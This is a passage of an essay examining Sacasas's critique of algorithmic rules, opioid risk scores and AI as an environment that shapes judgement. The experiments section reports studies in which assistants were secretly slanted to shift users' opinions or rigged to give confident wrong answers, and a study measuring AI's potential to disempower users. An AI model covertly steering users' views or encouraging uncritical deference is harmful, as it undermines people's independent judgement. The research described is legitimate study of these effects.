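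It is harder to establish how often this happens. Pozzi cites research by Picco and colleagues that reported a considerable rise in the number of patients whom doctors refused or dropped because of monitoring platforms. UNC Media Hub's *Pain Patients Cry For Help Amid Opioid Crisis* describes another patient whose doctor said he couldn't prescribe because of NarxCare. It also quotes an expert, Kolodny, who doubts that fear of the authorities explains the fall in opioid prescriptions. He thinks doctors have slowly realised that they made "a terrible mistake" in prescribing so freely. Some refusals may therefore be sound medical judgement, but a patient who gets no explanation can't tell whether hers was.

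Later research has cast doubt on the score. In September 2023 Bamboo Health released technical documentation showing that the model was a basic logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of an event. Its inputs included opioid doses and the number of doctors and pharmacies a patient had used. Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, rebuilt the model as closely as they could from that documentation and tested it on two large sets of patient records. The company had reported a precision of 0.75, meaning that 75 of every 100 patients the model flagged had the bad outcome, but for the rebuilt versions the figure was between 1 and 32.

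The comparison is imperfect, because the company had trained its model on overdose deaths, while Wang and colleagues had to use other signs of harm, such as treatment for addiction. They object that outsiders can't find out why the results differ, although doctors across the country rely on NarxCare's scores. They do not claim that the scores are wrong. Wang and colleagues write that NarxCare is used in over 20 states, while *The Rise of Clinical Decision Support Algorithms in Pain Management 2009–2024* reports its use in 52 of the 54 US monitoring programmes.

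A better score would help, but it wouldn't remove Sacasas's difficulty. Even by the company's own figure, 25 of every 100 flagged patients are not heading for the outcome the model predicts. Pozzi points out that seriously ill people tend to see several specialists, which the software can misclassify as "doctor shopping", going from one doctor to another to collect drugs. A doctor who knows the patient can tell the difference, but her knowledge helps only if she dares to act on it.

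### Code fetishism and the ideal of neutrality

Sacasas calls what goes wrong in such cases "code fetishism", the philosopher Charles Taylor's term for the rigid application of a code by people who have forgotten the goods it was meant to serve. NarxCare serves a real good, the prevention of overdoses. Pain relief is also a good, but a clinic that treats the score as the decision has stopped considering it. Sacasas sees the same forgetfulness in what Ellul called technique.

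Taylor wrote about codes in a foreword to a book of conversations with Ivan Illich. Illich took the Good Samaritan as his model of someone who freely helps the particular injured man in front of him. He thought that people who turn this freedom into a general duty to do good can lose sight of the person they are helping. They may end up, in his phrase, feeling responsible for "bombing the neighbour for his own good". Taylor concluded that moral life should centre on "networks of living concern", which must sometimes subvert the code. He acknowledged that the message came from "a certain theology" but thought everybody should hear it.

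Sacasas suspects that modern liberal societies drift toward code fetishism because of proceduralism, the view that fair rules and procedures can ground a just society without agreement on what a good life is. Citizens who can't agree on the good look for procedures that favour no one's view, and a supposedly neutral machine seems ideal for running them. For example, a court worried about prejudiced judges might buy an algorithm to help with sentencing. When people discover that the algorithm is also biased, they lose confidence in both the algorithm and the court.

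Sacasas traced the history of this link in *The Myth of the Machine*, published in The Convivial Society in May 2022. Seventeenth-century thinkers sought objective knowledge, eighteenth-century liberals sought impartial institutions, and people in the nineteenth century came to expect progress from supposedly neutral technology. In each case, he argues, the model was a machine that runs by itself without taking sides. He admits to painting "with very broad strokes", and the sequence is too neat to prove that one ideal produced the next, but it helps explain why people who distrust human judges so often turn to software.

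In The Point, Sacasas writes that codes "have their place", but that people need sound judgement to apply them, to the extent that the codes leave out things that matter. He also grants that rules may be the only workable way to govern behaviour on very large platforms. But he objects to the hope that a code could have a rule for every situation and leave nothing for anyone to judge.

### The case for rules

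Rules can protect people from someone else's bad judgement. If a doctor thinks that women exaggerate their pain, his female patients are better off with a protocol that tells him to treat it. Doctors' judgement had also failed before NarxCare spread. Kolodny's "terrible mistake" was one that doctors made in their own prescribing. *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms* reports 106,699 drug overdose deaths in the United States in 2021, most of them involving an opioid.

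A published rule also makes the people in power answerable. A family that a housing office turns down can read the criteria, show that it meets them and appeal. Sacasas treats algorithms mostly as a continuation of bureaucracy, but Farrell and Fourcade (2023) point out that algorithms, though they classify people as bureaucracies do, replace visible feedback with invisible feedback. Kathryn could not have argued with a formula that nobody would show her. Much of what went wrong in her case came from secrecy, which more and better rules could reduce. Wang and colleagues want regulators to demand the kind of evidence that Apple supplied before the US Food and Drug Administration cleared its watch to detect irregular heart rhythms.

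Rules also protect good work. In *Moral Deskilling*, a post on the group blog Crooked Timber, Forsyth (2025) describes how limits on class sizes once kept tutorials small enough for every student to take part. Staffing ratios gave nurses time to be attentive, and limits on shifts kept doctors from working while exhausted. The post is mainly about how such systems deteriorated. From the 1980s, managers broke professional virtue into small tasks they could check, until filling in forms left teachers and nurses little time for students and patients.

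That history fits Sacasas's argument well. A limit on shifts leaves the doctor free to use her judgement and makes her more likely to be awake when she does, while requiring a form for every step means treating her judgement as a risk. But a reader who commented under Forsyth's post gave an example that fits less well. Senior physicians in American hospitals resisted a campaign to make them wash their hands because they saw it as an affront to their autonomy. Management insisted and infection rates fell, so in this case it was right for a rule to override professional judgement.

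Another commenter raised Grenfell Tower, the London block where flammable cladding spread a fatal fire in 2017. The makers are said to have lied about their product. A small architecture firm can't test every supplier's claims, so the architect's honesty would not have revealed the lie.

Sacasas's argument allows for a hand-washing rule, because he tests a code by how much it leaves out. This rule leaves out very little, since clean hands are right for nearly every patient. The right dose for chronic pain depends on the patient's history, her other illnesses and what she can bear, so a score leaves out a great deal. Most disputes fall between these cases, and no one can use his test to settle them without first deciding which omissions matter.

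The European Union's AI Act is the most prominent current law built on the case for rules. It sorts AI systems by risk and bans a few uses. Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must manage risks, keep technical records and design for human oversight. An amendment has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, the National Law Review reported in July 2026.

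The Act leaves some decisions to human judgement. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to override its output, and they should know that people tend to trust it too much. This is close to what Sacasas asks for, but American doctors could already override NarxCare, and many were afraid to. Lawmakers could reduce that fear and make room for judgement, for instance with a rule that no doctor loses her licence merely for disagreeing with a score. But a law cannot give a doctor the attention she needs to see that a score is wrong about her patient.

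### Who chooses the goods?

Sacasas himself gives a stronger defence of proceduralism. In The Myth of the Machine, he follows the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who argued that Europeans sought certainty and neutrality because they were desperate to end the violence that followed the Reformation. People who had been killing one another over the true faith needed institutions that didn't require them to agree about it. Sacasas calls this the "dark side" of his thesis because he thinks those institutions are failing, and he asks what will hold back the conflict if they fail.

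His argument shows that procedures aren't enough, but not that a divided society can do without them. If a hospital's staff judge each case by the patient's good, a Catholic nurse and a secular surgeon may disagree about what that is for a dying man. They will need a fair way to decide, and that will itself be a procedure. The old question of whose ethics should guide a technology then becomes a question of who may set a rule aside. Taylor says that networks of concern must sometimes subvert the code, but a judge who is free to bend the law for a frightened teenager is also free to bend it for a friend.

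Sacasas's answer is to look for a "human scale", at which people know one another well enough to judge and take responsibility. This suits a school or a parish but is less help to someone who arrives in an emergency room among strangers, and small communities can treat outsiders badly when no wider rule restrains them. In The Myth of the Machine, he hints at some goods, including rootedness, meaningful work and lasting friendship. Most people would accept all of these but disagree about how much to give up for each, and he doesn't say who should decide.

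### Vallor's virtues and the limits of self-discipline

The philosopher Shannon Vallor shares Sacasas's concern with character but is more hopeful about cultivating it. In *Technology and the Virtues* (2016), she draws on Aristotelian, Confucian and Buddhist ethics to describe twelve "technomoral" virtues for living well with new technology, according to Dellinger's review, *Vallor's Technomoral Virtues* (2021). They include honesty, self-control, humility, courage, care and a practical wisdom suited to technological life. Sacasas wouldn't dispute the list, since he says searching for the truth online takes humility and courage.

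Sacasas warns that if a platform rewards spite thousands of times a day, few users can sustain the self-control that a programme asks of them. A teenager may learn civility in class on Monday and then spend the rest of the week on an app that rewards spite. Sacasas makes the same criticism of digital media literacy, which assumes that people with jobs and children have time to research every claim they meet.

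Vallor holds that people can reshape technologies "in the service of living well if our collective will demands it", so not everything depends on the user. Users would not need to be so saintly on a platform that encouraged less spite. But Sacasas doubts that a collective will exists, for the reasons he gave in 2017 when he denied that there was any "we" to choose. *Making Coders Moral Is Not a Good Enough Answer to AI Ethics*, in The New Atlantis, argues against the writer Dominic Burbidge that asking for virtue from the builders isn't enough either. A conscientious programmer at a company funded by advertising still has to ship what the company sells.

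The two positions complement each other more than they conflict. Vallor names the virtues that any reform would need, and Sacasas explains why people are unlikely to acquire those virtues in surroundings that discourage them. He later went further and doubted that careful use of AI would be enough.

The constitution that Anthropic released for its Claude models in January 2026 and the Model Spec that OpenAI reorganised in October 2026 both keep some firm rules but rely on the model's judgement in cases the rules don't cover. This reference's own inference is that a model that judged well might avoid code fetishism, but Sacasas's question would still be open, because it concerns what happens to the judgement of the person who relies on the model.

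## AI as an environment, 2024 to 2026: why careful use may not be enough

In April 1968 Ivan Illich told American students to stop volunteering in poor Mexican villages and go home. He accepted that they meant well but thought their intentions made no difference, because they barely spoke the language and could only advertise an American way of life to villagers who were in no position to turn them away. He said that if they had to help the poor, they should do it in the United States, among people who could tell them to go to hell.

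Sacasas used this speech to criticize the technology industry in "To Hell With Good Intentions, Silicon Valley Edition", which he published in The Convivial Society in autumn 2024. He compares companies that offer "AI for good" to the students. His worry about their help draws on what Illich called modernized poverty, the condition of people who depend on products and services for things they could once do themselves. A man who can't write a letter of condolence without a chatbot is poor in this sense, however good the letter is. Sacasas proposes testing a technology by imagining its ideal user and asking whether that person would be more fully human. Because the ideal user does everything the makers hope for, they can't blame every bad result on misuse.

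The analogy is strong when nobody asked for the help. In a footnote to his 2026 essay *Do Not Resign From Life*, Sacasas quotes a New Yorker article about a sixth-grade girl whose school laptop came with Google's Gemini installed. When she starts an essay, a prompt offers to help her write it. She dismisses it, and later another offers to edit the essay. She can't get rid of Gemini, because her school chose the laptop.

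The analogy is weaker when people choose the technology themselves. In The New Atlantis, the American Enterprise Institute's Council on AI Ethics describes Hannah Alice Simon, a blind student at Notre Dame. ChatGPT wrote practice problems for her in a format her screen reader could handle, and she passed mathematics and science courses that had been closed to her. A critic who called this poverty would be deciding for a stranger what she needs, which is what Illich accused the students of doing. Sacasas could answer that many people choose under pressure, because employers and advertisers warn them that they will be left behind. That applies to a clerk whose manager expects her to use a chatbot, but much less to Simon.

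### The kite and the flying machine

By 2026 Sacasas had a working thesis that AI, as companies currently deploy it, tends to demoralise people. He allowed for exceptions and called the evidence anecdotal. Clay Shirky, a vice-provost at New York University, had noticed that professors who used to be curious or angry about AI now often said they were sad, and found the same sadness among students. Marc Watkins, who also writes about universities, observed that a student doesn't have to use AI to be affected. She sees the advertisements, watches her classmates do their homework with it, and wonders whether her own skills matter.

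Sacasas answers her in *Do Not Resign From Life* with the example of the swallow-tailed kite, a bird of prey. People have built machines that fly faster and farther than the kite, but nobody concludes that it should stop flying. The kite doesn't fly to prove that it is unique. Likewise, he argues, people should go on thinking, judging and talking with others even if a machine can do these things as well or better, because doing them is good for people.

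Sacasas bases the case on joy because he thinks uniqueness is a bad foundation for dignity. If we value human beings because only they can reason, we have to revise that estimate whenever a machine reasons a little better. We avoid this problem if we value reasoning because it is part of a happy human life. Sacasas can therefore grant, for the sake of argument, that language models really think. In a footnote, he concedes that the two approaches overlap, since any answer to what makes us happy depends on some account of what we are.

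One reader found the essay "oddly defeatist" and wanted a defence of what is irreplaceable in people, such as the body and the taste that comes from experience. But that defence would again be vulnerable to the next machine, and Sacasas wants to escape that vulnerability. A more serious difficulty is that people, unlike the kite, have to earn a living. A translator who loses her clients can still translate poems for pleasure in the evening, but she has lost the eight hours a day in which she practised her craft. Sacasas says he is mostly concerned with the psychological and social side of the damage, and that people who turn machines against other people are "a different problem", but for the translator the two problems are the same.

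### Tool and environment

On 22 June 2026 Sacasas published *Your AI Is Not a Tool*, which he described as "mildly intemperate". He wrote that AI "is an environment, and you are in it", meaning that it surrounds people and alters their perception, whereas they can pick up a tool and put it down. He was tired of hearing that AI is just a tool and that all will be well if people learn to use it wisely. He concluded that the user's care and intention are "beside the point", and that confidence in one's own vigilance probably makes things worse.

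Sacasas drew on Marshall McLuhan and Ivan Illich for the view that careful use may not be enough. McLuhan, the Canadian theorist of media, held that a medium changes patterns of perception whatever its content, and he called the belief that only use matters "the numb stance of the technological idiot". Illich came to a similar view late in life. He decided that his earlier work, including *Tools for Conviviality*, was inadequate because he had missed the shift from an age of tools to an age of systems around the middle of the twentieth century. As far as Sacasas knows, Illich never worked out the distinction at length. Sacasas takes it to mean that a person can stand over a tool but can't stand outside a system. In 1988 Illich said he wanted to study "what tools do to our perception rather than what we can do with them", and by the mid-1990s he was arguing that instruments meant to extend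 the senses had left them useless.

Sacasas had argued since 2014 that even a hammer affects how its user sees the world. If every tool does that, AI's effect on the user can't be what makes it an environment rather than just a tool. AI seems to differ in that people can't easily get away from it. Watkins's student, who doubts her skills without ever opening a chatbot, and the girl with the school laptop are better examples of this than any heavy user.

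Several readers who commented in The Convivial Society thought the contrast was too sharp. One preferred a spectrum running from fire and writing to social media. Another pointed out that some small AI systems run on a single computer, do one job and are useful tools. Sacasas had said something similar two issues earlier, when he quoted the computer scientist Joanna Bryson's remark that AI is not one thing. His claim fits general-purpose chatbots, and software that now has them built in, much better than a program that finds tumours in scans.

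A third reader kept the word "tool" because companies want people to think of AI as a friend or a mind, and the word suggests neither. Sacasas should sympathize with that reason.

### Barba-Kay and the pope

Sacasas thought that even Pope Leo XIV had missed the point in *Magnifica Humanitas*, his May 2026 encyclical (a formal papal letter) on AI. The pope denied that technology is "inherently evil" but wrote that it is "never neutral", since it bears the marks of the people who design, fund, regulate and use it (quoted in Richards, 2026, *Pope Leo's Message in 'Magnifica Humanitas' Is One We All Need to Hear*). The philosopher Antón Barba-Kay, a friend of Sacasas, replied that this is exactly what people mean when they call technology neutral. If AI takes its character from the people behind it, good people can make it good. He compared calling AI a valuable tool that requires vigilance,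 as the encyclical does, to calling cocaine a valuable drug "that should be snorted with a pinch of salt".

Sacasas had criticised journalists on the same grounds in 2018. The criticism of the quoted sentence is fair, though "exactly" goes too far. People who think a gun is neutral usually mean that everything depends on who fires it, while the pope also holds investors and regulators responsible before anyone uses a technology. Other readers found more in the document. According to Commonweal, it asserts that choices and priorities are embedded in every technical artifact. Catholic Outlook's *Magnifica Humanitas* describes it as a response to AI as "a mental, cultural, and spiritual environment", which is nearly Sacasas's own phrase. At the Vatican launch, Rowlands (2026) said that these technologies are "not mere tools" and that, like languages, they carry cultures.

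Barba-Kay also compares AI to language, because both have countless uses and change the conditions in which people think and choose. But the comparison to cocaine suggests avoiding AI, while the comparison to language suggests learning to use it well, with a great deal of help, as children learn to speak. Literacy was an environment too, and most people are glad to live in it. So even if Sacasas is right that AI is an environment, he still needs a separate argument that it is a bad one.

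### What the experiments measured

Most of Sacasas's evidence for harm comes from conversation. One reader, who works at a company with 600,000 employees, told him that the teams using AI most carefully were losing the ability to tell a good option from a merely safe one. A computer scientist told him over lunch that he could feel his own judgement shifting. Such reports are worth following up, but they can't show how common the loss is or whether AI caused it.

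Sacasas also relies on two studies by way of Charley Johnson, in *AI Can Change Your Mind Without You Noticing*. Charley Johnson was answering Steven Johnson, an author and a co-founder of Google's NotebookLM, who recommends "cognitive uploading", or using AI to get more to think about. Steven Johnson gives a model his draft and asks what he is missing.

In the first study, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues had about 2,500 people write a short essay on a disputed social question. Some wrote alone, and others had an AI assistant that the researchers had secretly tuned to favour one side. The work appeared in Science Advances in March 2026, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. People who wrote with the slanted assistant ended up closer to its side, even if they accepted none of its suggestions. Warning people about the bias in advance made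 no difference, and those whose views had moved were no more likely than the others to say that the assistant had influenced them.

This is good evidence against the idea that a careful user is safe because she rejects what she disagrees with. It is weaker evidence for McLuhan's claim about the medium. Charley Johnson concludes that "the medium is doing the work, not the information", and Sacasas quotes him with approval. But the researchers chose which way the assistant leaned, and opinions moved that way, so the content of the suggestions clearly mattered. *Reactive Writers* (2026) supports McLuhan's claim somewhat better. In that study, one assistant's suggestions were often about global connectivity and another's were about addiction, bullying and loneliness. People who wrote with either one covered a narrower range of topics than people who wrote alone.

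In the second study, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known such puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people want to say that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had rigged to give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting one on others, with a short, confident explanation.

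In Shaw and Nave's laboratory experiment, people working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. With a chatbot available, the figure was 71.0% when the chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Having access to the chatbot raised people's confidence by nearly 12 percentage points, although about half its answers were false. Across their three experiments, people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong adopted its answer 73.2% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender. They distinguish it from offloading, in which a person gives a task to a machine but keeps checking the result.

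Some of Shaw and Nave's other findings don't fit Sacasas's view. When they paid people for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right, the share who rejected the chatbot's wrong answers rose from 20% to 42%. People who enjoy hard thinking, and those who scored well on a short intelligence test, deferred to the chatbot less. Participants who opened the chatbot once or never did about as well as people who had no access to it, so in that setting at least, people could leave it alone and be unaffected by it.

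Shaw told PsyPost, in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, that the experiments were not "a complete map of AI use in the wild". The rigged chatbot was wrong far more often than current models are on such puzzles, and Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better reasoner can be sensible. Sacasas's concern would remain even if the machine were always right, because a person who always defers gets no practice in judging. But an experiment that lasts an hour or less can't show whether that person loses the ability to judge.

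A study of doctors comes closer to the evidence a claim about formation needs, because it concerns what people can do after the AI is gone. Shaw and Nave cite research by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) on physicians who used AI during endoscopy, the examination of the inside of the body with a camera. The research indicated that repeated reliance on the AI's recommendations can make doctors worse at finding disease without it. But this finding concerns only one skill, and a less skilled doctor is not necessarily less patient or honest.

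Anthropic has tried to measure something closer to judgement. Its researchers examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025, as the council reports in The New Atlantis. They looked for the potential for "disempowerment", in which an AI's influence compromises the user's judgement. They found severe potential in one of every few thousand conversations and mild potential in about 1 in 60. Those rates are low for a single conversation, but someone who talks to a chatbot several times a day will have 60 conversations within weeks. The study also can't detect the slow change that Sacasas has in mind, which might not be visible in any single conversation.

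### If vigilance fails, what can training do?

Sacasas proposes that, instead of giving up, people take up "the training of our perception in an ascetical mode". Asceticism here means disciplined practice that trains the senses and attention, as fasting trains appetite. He contrasts this with media literacy, which mostly teaches people facts about media. Illich wanted a "reclaiming of the senses", which he thought people needed to be friends, because a technique that comes between them and what they see and hear also comes between them and each other. Sacasas calls this an unfinished project and gives no exercises.

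A long-time reader who supported the project saw a contradiction in it. If smartphones malform "even the most vigilant and virtuous user", the reader asked in a comment in The Convivial Society, "then what can training do?" The reader argued that asceticism makes sense only if it changes the outcome, and that if it teaches people what to refuse and when, it looks a lot like learning to use AI wisely, which Sacasas had just told everyone to stop talking about.

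The easiest reply is that influence comes in degrees. Sacasas concedes in passing that people differ in how well they resist, and Shaw and Nave's results support this. Training could then reduce the damage without preventing it, as exercise slows the loss of muscle in old age. This makes asceticism reasonable again, but Sacasas would have to give up his boldest sentence, since care is not beside the point if practice reduces the harm.

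Refusal gives Sacasas a better answer, because the evidence against careful use is stronger than the evidence against abstaining. People who rejected every suggestion from a biased assistant still shifted their opinions, but they had read the suggestions, which someone who writes the first draft with the assistant switched off has not. Refusal also fits the essay on the kite, in which Sacasas tells people to keep doing certain things themselves. The reader is still right that a woman who uses AI for her tax return and never for letters to her daughter is using it wisely. Sacasas would do better to say that using AI wisely includes often not using it, and that people shouldn't trust themselves to stay unchanged when they do use it.

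Some people can't refuse, and those who can must first notice what is happening, which the people in Williams-Ceci's experiment didn't. Friendship could help here more than Sacasas explains. A friend who has read someone's letters for ten years may notice before the writer does that the letters have become blander. The experiments hint at something similar. A general warning did nothing, but telling participants after each puzzle whether the answer was right helped a lot. Most situations in life have no answer to check against, so other people have to supply the correction. But they live in the same environment, and teammates who all use the same chatbot may drift in the same direction and find nothing odd in each other's work.

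### A council, and communities that choose

The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, announced its Council on AI Ethics in February 2026. The council has nineteen members and is modeled on the President's Council on Bioethics, which Leon Kass first led. Brian Boyd wrote its founding document, "Offloading Ourselves", with contributions from two other members, and The New Atlantis published it that summer. The council starts from character, whereas most AI ethics committees work on issues such as bias, job losses and safety. One of its stated assumptions is "You are what you repeatedly do", which is close to Sacasas's starting point.

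The council reasons from stories and from the unease they cause. In one, ChatGPT at first restored a sense of agency to the writer Meghan O'Rourke, who has a chronic illness, by doing work she lacked the energy for. Later, after she had uploaded her books so that it could imitate her, she felt as if a ghost had taken over her brain and was moving her fingers. Simon, the blind student, tells a happier story. The council infers from such cases that different types of AI incline people toward or away from flourishing, and that people should build more of the good ones. This view is more hopeful than Sacasas's picture of a single environment, and it gives designers something to do. But O'Rourke and Simon used the same product, so the type of AI can't fully explain why their experiences differed.

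Unease is also an unreliable guide. People have felt it about things they later came to value, and the council itself expects unease about AI to fade as people get used to it. The council says that gut feelings "may provoke more than they prove". It declines to say which vision of a good life is right or what society should do, so for now it can start the discussion that Sacasas wants, but nobody has to act on the result.

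Boyd had gone further under his own name in *Why We Need Amistics for AI* (The New Atlantis, 2024). The word "Amistics" comes from Neal Stephenson's novel *Seveneves*. It is named after the Amish and refers to the choices a culture makes about which technologies to accept. Boyd proposes that communities first decide on their aims and then adopt only the kinds of AI that serve them.

Boyd developed the idea in response to a project that tried to speak for everyone. With funding from OpenAI, the Meaning Alignment Institute had ChatGPT interview about 500 people on contested moral questions, condense their answers into "value cards" and ask others which value was wiser in a given situation. Most participants (89%) agreed that the process had treated their preferred value fairly. Boyd admired the work but objected, following MacIntyre, that power belongs to whoever decides which options people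 choose between. In one example, a parent tells the chatbot that her son hates his Ritalin and is bored at school, and it asks her what a good school day would look like for him. Boyd might tell a fellow father to take the boy out of that school, but he doubts that any company would let its chatbot say so.

His alternative includes separate chatbots for separate traditions, such as an Orthodox Jewish one and a classical liberal one. That would make it clearer whose ethics a user was getting, but it would do little about Sacasas's worry. A girl who asks a chatbot from her own tradition whether to forgive her sister has still not asked her grandmother, and she may get less practice at working out such questions herself.

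The more promising part of the proposal is cooperation among parents, which involves no software. Boyd notes that parents can resist "Everyone else has one!" much more easily when their children's friends don't all have one. This is the shared practice that the reader's objection calls for, and it already exists in places. Boyd admits that it depends on a community that agrees about what is good for its children, and that a public school superintendent may answer to too many people to hold any such shared view. Parents who keep chatbots out of their homes can support one another, but a girl with a school laptop will still get the prompts, and some of her classmates' parents will be glad of them.
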